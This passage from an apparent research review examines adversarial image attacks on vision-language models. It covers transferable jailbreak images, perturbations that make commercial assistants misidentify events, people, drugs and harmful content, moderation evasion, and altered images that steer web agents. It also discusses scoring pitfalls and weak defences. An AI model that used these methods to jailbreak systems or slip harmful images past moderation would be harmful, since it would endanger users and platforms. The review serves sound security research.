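| Kimi-VL | 4.4% | not reported | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The image made a large difference on Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, so the attack did transfer to those models. The first two come from the same developer as the surrogate, though Cui and colleagues say that their training differed. GLM-4.1V belongs to an unrelated family. A separate scoring system rated how specific and convincing the harmful answers were, from 0 to 1. With the attack, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V and from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat, so the successes were not just nonsense that escaped a refusal filter.

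Results on SafeBench, another set of requests, are less clear because many models answer its questions anyway. The five victim models complied with 41% of them on average without an attack and 71% with UltraBreak. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) also used SafeBench in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, which reported that an image trained on several models worked on unseen ones. A success rate on this benchmark therefore means little without the rate for the unattacked model.

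The ablations show that both the restrictions (the transformations and the smoothness penalty) and the new loss contributed. With the added text alone, the average AdvBench success rate on Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V was 4%. An image optimised without the restrictions raised it to only 13%, although the same image succeeded on 63% of requests with the surrogate. This is close to the failure that Schaeffer and colleagues found on a different set of models. The average was 24% with the restrictions and the usual loss, and 46% with the full method. The new loss was especially important for Qwen2.5-VL, where success was 3% without it and 36% with it.

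UltraBreak differs from the earlier study in the loss, the wording of the requests, the models attacked, the judge and how freely the image could vary. Both take an output-level approach and set no perturbation budget. Cui and colleagues did not test UltraBreak on the Prismatic models, so it is unknown whether it would succeed where the earlier images failed.

The finished image also contains visible shapes resembling letters, which the transformations produced and the smoothness penalty made clearer. Cui and colleagues suggest that many VLMs respond to these shapes because developers train them to read text in images. If so, UltraBreak partly resembles rendered-text injection. Visible shapes don't matter in a jailbreak, but they would reveal an instruction hidden in someone else's photograph, so UltraBreak is no evidence that a small perturbation could achieve the same result.

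### Results on commercial models

Cui and colleagues also tried UltraBreak on five commercial models, using a milder selection of requests:

| Victim | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The first three are the small versions in their families. Judging by the percentages, each was tested on about 50 requests, so the attack produced between five and seven additional successes per model. Some of these may be due to the added text, which the team did not test separately on commercial models. The attack showed no sign of transferring to the two larger models. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size, because their tests on open models showed better transfer from larger surrogates and to smaller victims. Stronger safety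 training in the larger models would explain the result equally well.

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, report higher success rates with a method that targets attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A model's instructions usually come before the image and the user's question. The attack adds one term to the usual loss to reduce attention to those opening tokens and another to increase attention to the image. A model that attends little to its safety instructions should be less likely to follow them. Adding these terms raised success on AdvBench from 69% to 94% on the surrogate, Qwen-VL. When the team artificially restored attention to the opening tokens, success in a smaller test fell from 88% to 26%, which supports their account of how the attack works on that model.

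They then gave images optimised on Qwen-VL, with a budget of 32/255, to three commercial models:

| Victim | Standard attack, average | Attention attack, average | Attention attack, range over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.0% | 15.2–18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.9% | 29.6% | 12.1–41.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.6% | 34.8% | 11.4–58.7% |

The main text of *Seeing No Evil* gives much higher rates of 52.0%, 39.6% and 54.8%. The averages in the table are more credible because they match the paper's results for each benchmark. Even these may overstate transfer, since Li, Ren and Zhu do not report how often the three models complied without an attack. The standard attack is a poor substitute for that baseline because its images can make a model more cautious. When Cui and colleagues tested this older attack, it lowered the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 28%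 to 12% and on Claude 3 Haiku from 6% to zero.

The images are also very fragile. Saving one as a compressed JPEG cut success on Qwen-VL itself from 92% to 6%, and shrinking it by a tenth and enlarging it again cut success to 10%. An image that usually fails on its own surrogate after such processing seems unlikely to work well on an unrelated commercial model. All three victims also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about later assistants.

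Lin and colleagues tested newer models from the same three companies, but with images optimised on LLaVA-1.5 and without the attention terms. They again allowed up to 100 images per request. Across three sets of requests, the standard attack succeeded on 0–1% of requests with GPT-5, 1–3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4–16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their method, FORCE, which makes the attack less dependent on fine detail in the image and on the surrogate's early layers, raised these rates by at most three percentage points. With only one image per request, the standard attack succeeded on 1% of requests with Gemini and none with the other two.

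The image may not have caused some of these rare successes. In one published example, GPT-5 gives safety advice about cannabis edibles. In another, Claude discusses controlling pest birds and recommends leaving it to licensed professionals. Both models might well have answered the same questions this way without an image.

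## Do images that imitate another picture fool commercial assistants?

Images that imitate another picture often fool current commercial assistants, even when the attacker uses a technique about ten years old. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich used ordinary gradient descent to bring an image's vectors close to those of a target on several public CLIP encoders, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They chose a basic attack so that its success rates would show the least an attacker could achieve.

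The team tried the images on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Llama 4 Maverick and versions of Gemini 3. They picked suitable source and target images by hand, as a real attacker would, so the results don't show how often the attack works on a random pair.

### Historical events, faces and products

The Apollo 11 photograph that ChatGPT called fake was one of eight pictures of well-documented events. The others included the September 11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and Japan's surrender in 1945. Zhang and colleagues altered each picture to match the phrase "fake news" and asked every model five times whether it was authentic, for 40 trials per model. In a second experiment, they altered photographs of ten celebrities, making each one resemble each of the other nine, and asked the models to name the person in each of the 90 resulting images.

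| Model | Real event judged fake | Named the intended celebrity | Failed to name the real celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |

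The Gemini row combines results from two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the historical events and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the celebrities. Zhang and colleagues write that the attack fooled every model except Claude in most trials, but their figure for Qwen is just under half. Seven of the eight photographs fooled every model at least once in five attempts.

The "fake" verdicts are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models called the unaltered photographs fake, and the altered ones had been tampered with. In a separate test, the team showed Claude, Grok and ChatGPT an original image next to its altered copy, and all three could tell from the visible noise which one had been manipulated. Some models may therefore have called the historical photographs fake because they detected the noise. Altering the same photographs to match an unrelated phrase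 would have shown how much the words "fake news" contributed.

In the celebrity experiment, the models usually failed to name the real person, but they named the attacker's choice in only 22% to 54% of cases. Preventing a correct identification is evidently much easier than causing a particular wrong one. The rates for preventing correct identification may be somewhat too high, since they count any answer without the right name and the team gives no figure for unaltered photographs.

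Claude and GPT avoided this test by declining to name people, but not in every case. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a newspaper report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki so that it resembled a picture of Elon Musk. When asked who the person in the article was, both models answered Musk every time, although the article named Ahn. They had declined to answer a similar question about a report of a drug arrest.

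The best-controlled results come from systems that edit or generate images, because the team also tested them on unaltered pictures. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request for a new picture of ten public figures and accepted every request for ten AI-generated faces. After the team altered the public figures' photographs to resemble those faces, the model accepted 86 of 100 requests. Three image generators refused to make cartoons from ten explicit pictures, but accepted between 70% and 100% of requests after the team altered the pictures so that they resembled dolls or teddy bears to an encoder. Grok's generator refused to remove clothing from pictures of women but not of men. The attack made it accept 81% of the requests it had refused.

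In all three tests, the new image generally still showed the original subject. Zhang and colleagues infer that the part of these systems that decides whether to allow a request seems to rely on the image's vectors, which match the target's, while the generator reproduces what is visible.

The team also tried the attack on shopping advice. All the models preferred a $440 Casio watch to a $50 one. After the team altered the photograph of the cheaper watch to resemble a $10,000 Rolex, all the models recommended the cheaper watch. The test used only one pair of products, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

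### An honest answer about a picture that is not there

As with the Apollo photograph, the model answers the user's question honestly, but as if it had been shown a different picture. When Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a picture of a woman beside a copy altered to resemble a man, it described two different people of different genders. The image contained no instruction to lie, and Claude's answer fairly described what its vision encoder had apparently passed on.

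Zhang and colleagues work out what such an attack can achieve by imagining an attacker with complete control over what the model sees, which they call a perception oracle. The user sees one picture, but the model receives another and answers truthfully about that one. This attacker can succeed only if the desired answer would be a truthful reply to the user's question about some picture. A real attacker, whose control is imperfect, cannot do better.

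An attacker might want an assistant with access to current news to announce that Elon Musk has died. But if a user asks "who died today?", "Elon Musk" would not be an honest answer, whatever picture the assistant sees. When the team tried something similar with Grok, Grok rejected the rumour because it found no other reports of a death.

The attacker can still spread the rumour by choosing the question as well as the picture. Zhang and colleagues took a headline announcing the death of a famous billionaire, altered it to resemble a photograph of Musk to a model, and asked Grok "who is it?" on the social network X. Grok answered that it was Musk, which was correct for the photograph being imitated. A reader would see the headline followed by Musk's name and conclude that he had died, although Grok never said so.

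The same reasoning rules out much of what a prompt injection can do. For example, the job applicant's CV photograph is supposed to make a recruiter's chatbot recommend a website or follow a new rule for the rest of the conversation. If the recruiter asks what the photograph shows, no picture would make either response an honest answer.

An attacker can do serious harm within these limits. Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of its packaging to resemble a prenatal supplement and asked whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning, but every other model said yes in all five attempts. The team also altered a photograph of a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, to resemble an edible oyster mushroom, and Grok said it was safe to eat. People ask such questions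 because they cannot judge the picture themselves, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake.

Platforms that use these models to screen images are also at risk. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to detect violent, sexual, shocking and illegal content in images. After they altered the images to resemble harmless scenes, the average detection rate fell from 76% to 9% on GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% on Claude. The models supported their verdicts with innocent descriptions, such as people walking near a wall. An attacker who uploads such an image only needs the model to miss what it shows, so even a poor imitation may be enough.

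Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training is no defence against this kind of attack, because the model's answers are already meant to be honest and harmless. They are mostly right, but training a model to refuse a whole class of questions can help. Such training kept Claude and GPT from naming anyone in the celebrity experiment, whatever the image resembled. Letting the assistant search the web for the picture may not help, because the same perturbation can mislead the search engine. When the team altered a photograph of Donald Trump to resemble Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

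### What makes the attack fail

Legible text in the source image is the clearest obstacle to the attack. Zhang and colleagues first altered only the photographs in their newspaper screenshots, and the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, including the text. Even then, it failed if the user asked what the article said about the person, because the model read the headline, looked up the article and gave the right name. The medicine packages also have large lettering, and the team had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255 to overcome it.

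A long answer can reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller that doctors consider safe in pregnancy, to resemble Roaccutane. Grok warned that the drug could severely harm the baby, but it also named Roaccutane, which would puzzle anyone looking at a box of Tylenol. Asking for a one-sentence answer removed the mention of Roaccutane. An attacker can add that request when posting the question publicly, but not when only sending the image to someone else.

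The perturbation budget has a large effect. In the celebrity experiment, the models almost never named the attacker's choice at 4/255, and did so much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. Nie and colleagues measured the effect on six commercial models, with ordinary scenes and a stronger attack:

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
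| 8/255 | 52.0% | 40.0% | 53.0% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 64.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

The figures for the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, so they probably come from only about 100 images each. The trend is still clear, and it means the attacker has to choose between reliability and stealth. Zhang and colleagues found that even perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 can leave visible traces in a high-resolution picture.

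The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on the goal. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of an Apple Watch to resemble a toy watch made of candy, a perturbation budget of 4/255 was enough to make most models stop recommending the watch. This attack only had to make the product look cheaper to the model, whereas naming a particular celebrity depends on fine details of the face.

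The attack also worked better between people of the same gender, and worst at making a man look like a woman, where it succeeded 23% of the time. With only ten celebrities, such differences could also come from pose, lighting or the angle of the face. For ordinary scenes, the choice of source and target seems to matter little. Jia and colleagues found that the average CLIP similarity between the two images before the attack was almost the same for successful attacks (about 0.475) as for failed ones (0.466).

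### Larger tests on newer models

Jia and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often the attack works with arbitrary pictures. They used their 2026 follow-up to FOA-Attack, called IAU-FOA, to make 1,000 photographs resemble 1,000 randomly chosen targets. The budget was 16/255, twice what Zhang's team usually allowed. They scored the answers in the same way as in the M-Attack tests, with a similarity of at least 0.5 counting as a success. In August 2026 they tested five commercial models that were then recent:

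| Victim | Best earlier attack | IAU-FOA | Average similarity with IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% | 0.65 |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% | 0.54 |

The 66.7% average on the five newer models is more trustworthy than the method's higher scores on older models, because Jia and colleagues did not use the newer models to choose the method's settings. The average is therefore closer to what an attacker could expect from a model that nobody has attacked before. On the six earlier commercial models, which they did use to choose the settings, the success rate was 85.5% with 100 image pairs but 75.0% with 1,000. Part of that gap may come from fitting the settings to the smaller set.

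A success usually means the model named the right subject, not that it described the whole target scene. The judge's instructions assign scores from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, and each model's average similarity fell within or below that range.

Parts of the original picture also survive in the models' descriptions. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, and many models described geese or ducks beside a colourful dock. When they altered a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, several models reported sheep in a red vehicle, and some mentioned the name Yamaha, which was on the boat. A few models called the images surreal, distorted or digitally manipulated, which might warn an attentive user.

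Nie and colleagues' method, O-Attack, differs from Jia's in how it matches the target. Earlier attacks compare images only at a CLIP encoder's last layer. O-Attack compares them at several of the later layers, on the theory that features these layers share are more likely to exist in other models. It also steers the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the source. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, its success rate averaged 77.1% across ten models, ranging from 62% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 86% on Grok.

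O-Attack's rates are somewhat higher than IAU-FOA's on the three models that both teams tested, but the difference may come from how each team ran its tests. Both teams also tested an older attack, MPCAttack, with the same budget and apparently the same surrogates. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 76.7% of cases in Nie's test and 62.1% in Jia's. The choice of images or details of the scoring must account for that difference, so a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between two papers is weak evidence that one attack is stronger. Both teams found that the best attacks redirect most current commercial models most of the time.

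The attack also makes models worse at answering specific questions. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the original photographs and scored the answers against people's answers. Average accuracy fell from 61% on the unaltered photographs to 16% on the altered ones. This test measures disruption, since a wrong answer need not be about the target picture.

Two other teams report similar effects. In *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) used a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to blend the target's content into the picture. They report that the resulting images fooled GPT-5 and Grok-4. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded altered images through the browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and published examples in which all three described the target. Such an image can therefore survive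 whatever processing these websites apply to uploads.

A model's resistance can change greatly from one generation to the next. M-Attack had succeeded on about 60% of images with GPT-4o and 6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Nie and colleagues repeated it with the same three types of encoder and the same similarity threshold, the rate fell to 29% on GPT-5.4 and rose to 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking also depends on what the models are asked, since Claude was the least likely to call real events fake in Zhang's experiment. The teams of Zhang, Jia and Nie did not test GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and given these shifts, it would be unwise to guess how those models would do from their predecessors' results.

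### Cleaning the image, or thinking for longer

A company could process every uploaded image in the hope of destroying the perturbation. Jia and colleagues tried six ways of doing this on the six older commercial models, with 100 image pairs for each:

| Processing | Success rate of IAU-FOA |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that reduces differences between neighbouring pixels | 73.7% |
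| ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the image | 61.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a neural network trained to restore clean images | 58.7% |

The attack still worked in most cases after every kind of processing. JPEG compression lowered its success rate by only about five percentage points, although it had nearly eliminated the effect of Li, Ren and Zhu's jailbreak images on their own surrogate. The difference is plausible because an imitation builds up recognisable features of the target across the picture and depends less on exact pixel values.

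A median filter lowered the success rate by 25 points, so processing the image offers some protection. But the filter also blurs small print and other details that users may want the assistant to read, and Jia and colleagues did not measure this loss. They also did not test attackers who prepare for the defence, for example by applying a median filter during the optimisation. Such attackers might achieve higher success rates than those in the table.

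Giving the model more time to reason doesn't reliably help either. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found no consistent fall in the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort, though the increase may be chance. In one case, GPT-5.5 wasn't fooled by an image when it answered immediately, but described the attacker's target after reasoning at length. Reasoning about an image starts from the same misleading vectors, so it can make a false description more coherent without making it more accurate.

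## Does changing an assistant's answer amount to delivering the attacker's message?

Changing an assistant's answer is much easier than making it pass on a particular message, and a single attack success rate can fail to distinguish the two. If a recruiter's chatbot mistakes a job applicant's altered CV photograph for a beach scene, the applicant gains nothing, but many studies would count the attack as a success.

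### One answer, four scores

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that a chatbot will tell the user to book a table at the Harbour Café. The target picture is a poster with that sentence on it. Given the original photograph, the chatbot answers, "A brown dog is lying on a lawn." Given the altered one, it answers, "A poster for a seaside café, with some blurred writing." Four common scoring rules disagree about this invented answer:

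| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The answer differs from the original answer | Success |
| The answer's similarity to a description of the target picture exceeds a threshold | Success at 0.3 or 0.5 but failure at 0.7, if a judge rates the similarity at 0.6 |
| The answer contains the keyword "café" | Success |
| The answer matches the attacker's sentence | Failure |

A study of this one image could therefore report a success rate of 100% or 0%, depending on the rule it used. The first rule is the easiest to satisfy because it would count even "A brown puppy is resting on the grass", a correct answer in different words. Exact matching can be too strict. If the chatbot described the dog correctly and then added the invitation, it would have delivered the attacker's message, but Bailey and colleagues' rule would record a failure because the entire output has to match.

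Published success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Grounding-Driven Attack* counts a caption as a success if a judge finds it wrong, and reports 81.7% on GPT-5.4. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) required the answer to resemble a chosen target and reached 44.5% on the same model, with twice the perturbation budget. The first attack isn't necessarily stronger, because its task was easier. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested M-Attack on four open models, where M-Attack's average success rate was 42.6% without a target and 14.1% with one.

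### Disruption and delivery in the same answers

Liu and Lao measured disruption and payload delivery on the same set of answers. They chose seven short messages, including a web address, an advertisement and a request for a card number, and altered the pictures in two stages. First, they used output-level optimisation on two, three or four open VLMs to make an image that would cause the models to output the message whatever the user asked. This image looked nothing like a photograph. AnyAttack's network then turned it into a perturbation within a budget of 16/255, which they added to three photographs and four screenshots or scanned documents.

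The models then answered 15 harmless questions about each altered picture and its original, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers. A text-matching program counted an answer as changed if its similarity to the answer about the original picture was below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separately judged how much the answer had changed and how much of the attacker's message it contained.

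| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Changed answer, by text matching | 66.4% |
| Substantially or completely different answer, by the judge | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the message | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The message, or something of the same kind | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The message, nearly word for word | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The 66.4% is an average of two extremes. Three of the models changed at least 98.6% of their answers, while BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, changed none because it repeated the question regardless of the image. Without BLIP-2, about 99.5% of answers changed and 1.1% contained a trace of the message, so the gap between the two rates remains.

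Text matching also exaggerates the disruption. It counted all of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers as changed, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56% of them. Liu and Lao did not test random noise of the same strength, which might also have changed the wording, so it is unclear how much of the disruption depended on the optimisation.

Most of the 50 hits would be useless to an attacker. When the message was about an election, for example, a model described a photograph as a collage of text that included the word "PRESIDENT". When the message was a request for a card number, DeepSeek-VL described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and the name of a bank. Some of these traces may be coincidences, especially since the judge was shown the message and told which answer came from the altered picture. Scoring the same answers against one of the other six messages would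 have shown how often a trace appears by chance.

The two near-verbatim hits seem to be the same case repeated with a different set of surrogates. In both, Qwen2.5-VL-3B printed a web address when shown the Python screenshot. The model left out the word "visit", so neither answer would pass a strict exact match. The address is also a standard placeholder in programming examples, so a model that had misread a page of code might print it unprompted. An address invented for the experiment would have been a better test.

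One message told the model to disregard earlier instructions and say yes, and it produced no hits. The scoring rule could have missed a success, because it checked for the words of the message and a model that obeyed would only have said yes. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), a study of instructions written in images of documents, avoids this problem by scoring separately whether a model reports an instruction, understands it and carries it out.

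The hit rate was nearly the same for screenshots and documents (29 of 3,780 pairs, 0.77%) as for photographs (21 of 2,835, 0.74%). Liu and Lao nevertheless conclude that the hits cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number would look natural, and their clearest cases do fit this pattern. With only seven pictures, it is also hard to separate the effect of picture type from that of the individual picture.

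### Why so few messages got through

Much of the message may have been lost in the second stage. AnyAttack's network receives only the CLIP vector of the optimised image, a list of 768 numbers, and was trained to imitate pictures rather than preserve wording. Liu and Lao acknowledge that this step partly erases the message. In one case, the model gave an email address at a different company from the one the attacker chose. Liu and Lao do not report how often the first-stage images delivered the messages, so the size of the loss is unknown.

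Bailey and colleagues' attack on LLaVA delivered exact text under an even smaller limit on changes to the image. The low delivery rate therefore reflects this two-stage method more than the limits of what an altered image can convey.

Liu and Lao's main experiment does not measure transfer, because each model was tested on images that had been optimized against that same model. Their only test on an outside model was a single upload of the successful code screenshot to GPT-4o, and they did not keep the transcript. GPT-4o reported distortion, read the Python correctly and did not print the address. The main experiment shows that disruption and delivery can differ by a factor of nearly 90 in the same answers, but it does not show how often a better attack would deliver its message.

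### Thresholds and keywords

For images that imitate another picture, the success rate depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Yuan and colleagues made 1,000 altered images with an encoder-level method called FRA-Attack and scored the answers at four thresholds:

| Similarity required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
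| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The same answers from GPT-5.4 can thus support a claim that the attack usually works or that it almost never does. Researchers still use the most lenient threshold, 0.3. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy adopted it for their main results, and Ding and colleagues applied it even when judging whether an answer matched a target sentence.

The threshold can also change which attack appears stronger. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRA-Attack beat its closest rival, M-Attack-V2, 67.4% to 65.9% at a threshold of 0.5, but lost 45.5% to 48.6% at 0.7. These differences are too small to justify preferring either attack.

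A success rate based on keywords depends just as much on the scoring rule researchers choose. In a smaller test by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mentioned at least one keyword from the target picture in 73% of its answers and every keyword in 20%. Researchers also define a match differently. Yuan and colleagues accept synonyms, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also count keywords that the description only implies.

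### Successes that need no attack

Yuan and colleagues do not report how often unaltered images would pass their test, but their results for four older, weaker attacks give a rough idea. At a threshold of 0.3, these attacks succeeded on no more than 11% of images on 11 of the models tested, but on 54% to 68% on the open model Gemma-3-27B. This makes FRA-Attack's 77% on Gemma-3 less impressive, since the older attacks fail on almost every other model.

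Raising the threshold to 0.9 did not remove the anomaly. The weak attacks still succeeded on 4% to 10% of images with Gemma-3, and on none with the other 11 models. One possible cause is that the victim model describes both the altered image and the target. If it sometimes gives the same stock reply to both, perhaps that it cannot see a picture, the judge will score the two as a near-perfect match. Human-written descriptions of the target would prevent this, and *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack* recommends using such reference answers where they exist.

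On the other 11 models, the weak attacks succeeded on at most 2% of images at a threshold of 0.5, so the missing baseline probably makes little difference to the main results for those models.

Testing the plain request without the attack matters more for jailbreaks, as the SafeBench results showed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends sending the plain request with the same number of attempts and the same settings as the attack. Some requests in these tests are also not actually forbidden. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation that reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argues that the test requests did not properly represent what OpenAI's policy prohibited, so an answer to one of them was not evidence of a successful attack.

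### Can automatic judges recognise a success?

A program can search for an exact sentence, but looser definitions of success usually require a language model as judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human raters, using answers to text jailbreaks. People rated 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had marked as harmful and, by the paper's counts, agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

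This test was unusually hard because it left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily, so the judges' accuracy over all answers would be higher. But a success rate counts only the answers a judge accepted, so wrongly accepted answers inflate it. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight scoring methods on one set of answers and found the same weakness in a classifier that outperformed general-purpose language models. The classifier was right about 80% of the answers overall, but only 53% of the answers it counted as jailbreaks were actually jailbreaks.

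Changing the language model that judges whether an attack succeeded does not always change the result much. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) rescored one set of answers from GPT-4o with a different model and the same instructions, and the attack's success rate moved only from 82.0% to 81.1%. This agreement doesn't show that either model agrees with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six scoring methods, using the same language model wherever a method needs one, and warns that an attack's apparent strength can depend substantially on the method. The definition of success may therefore matter more than the model that applies it.

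The same caution applies to Liu and Lao's judge. They say they checked it against a "human labeller", but the labeller was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two agreed well overall, though DeepSeek rated four of the nine answers in which Claude found a partial or weak trace of the message lower than Claude did. The true number of traces may be higher than 50, but errors on this scale would not make delivery as common as disruption.

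### Retries, small samples and unequal rivals

An attacker who can try again will succeed more often. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* reports that one kind of instruction worked less often on a Qwen model in an image than in ordinary text, by 37 percentage points with a single wording but only three when the attacker could try eight. GPT-5-nano remained harder to attack through images however many wordings the researchers tried. Retries also give an automatic judge more chances to make a mistake, which is especially concerning in Lin and colleagues' tests with up to 100 images per request.

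A large number of answers can come from a small sample of images. Liu and Lao's 6,615 pairs involve only 147 altered pictures, made from 21 optimised images, which means many of the answers are not independent evidence. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) tests each target on 30 new images. With 30 images, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 68%. When Ding and colleagues expanded a test on GPT-4o from 100 images to 1,000, their success rate fell from 74% to 65%.

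Comparisons between attacks also depend on how researchers adapt the older ones. Ding and colleagues wanted the victim model to output a chosen sentence, but the main attacks they compared against, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, imitate natural pictures. They adapted both by using a picture of the written sentence as the target, so their results don't show how the new method compares with one designed to deliver text. Yuan and colleagues switched off the part of M-Attack-V2 that gathers extra target pictures, so that every attack used a single target picture. This makes the comparison more even, but FRA-Attack's lead of 12 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6 is over a reduced version of M-Attack-V2.

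## Do such images steer agents that browse, click and remember?

An altered image can steer an agent when misleading it about what the image shows is enough to change its decision, and this has worked on commercial models. Images meant to make an agent run a specific program have worked only on the models used to make them. An agent is a VLM connected to software that carries out its decisions. A web agent, for example, receives a screenshot of a page, decides what to do next, and sends the software a command to click, type or scroll.

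### What the agent has to get wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a white phone, and a seller has only black ones. If the seller's photograph makes the agent see a black phone as white, the agent may buy it while trying to do what the user asked. The attack works like the one that made chatbots recommend a cheap watch, except that here the mistake leads to a purchase.

Making an agent run a chosen program is harder, because the model has to write every token of the program correctly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90% and samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will write a 33-token program correctly about 3% of the time and a 52-token program about 0.4% of the time.

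An agent choosing between a few products will sometimes pick the attacker's product without any attack. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports results for 200 scenarios in which an agent had to choose between a cheap item and an expensive one. The agent chose the expensive item in 4% of scenarios with unaltered pictures, 7% with random noise and 82% with an optimised image. The attacker had the weights of the agent's model, Qwen-VL-Chat, so the 82% is not a transfer rate.

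### False pictures on web pages

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested closed models on 200 tasks in copies of shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites. The attacker was an ordinary site user, such as a seller, who could alter one picture by up to 16/256. That picture usually filled less than 5% of the screenshot. Some attacks aimed to make the agent misreport something, such as an item's colour, and others aimed to make it take an action, such as adding the item to the cart.

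A script checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. The team used only tasks that an agent had completed without an attack, and chose goals that required a different result, so accidental successes should be rare. Each test began on the page with the altered image, so the success rates don't account for the chance that an agent never visits that page.

For closed models, the team used four CLIP encoders as surrogates and maximised

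S(x′) = Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x′), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x′), Tᵢ(z⁻))],

where Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text parts of encoder i. The sentence z describes what the model should see, such as "a white cellphone", and z⁻ describes what it should stop seeing, such as "a black cellphone". When the team asked GPT-4V to caption the altered pictures, 71% of its captions matched the target. Without the second sentence the rate was 46%, and with only one encoder it was between 9% and 31%.

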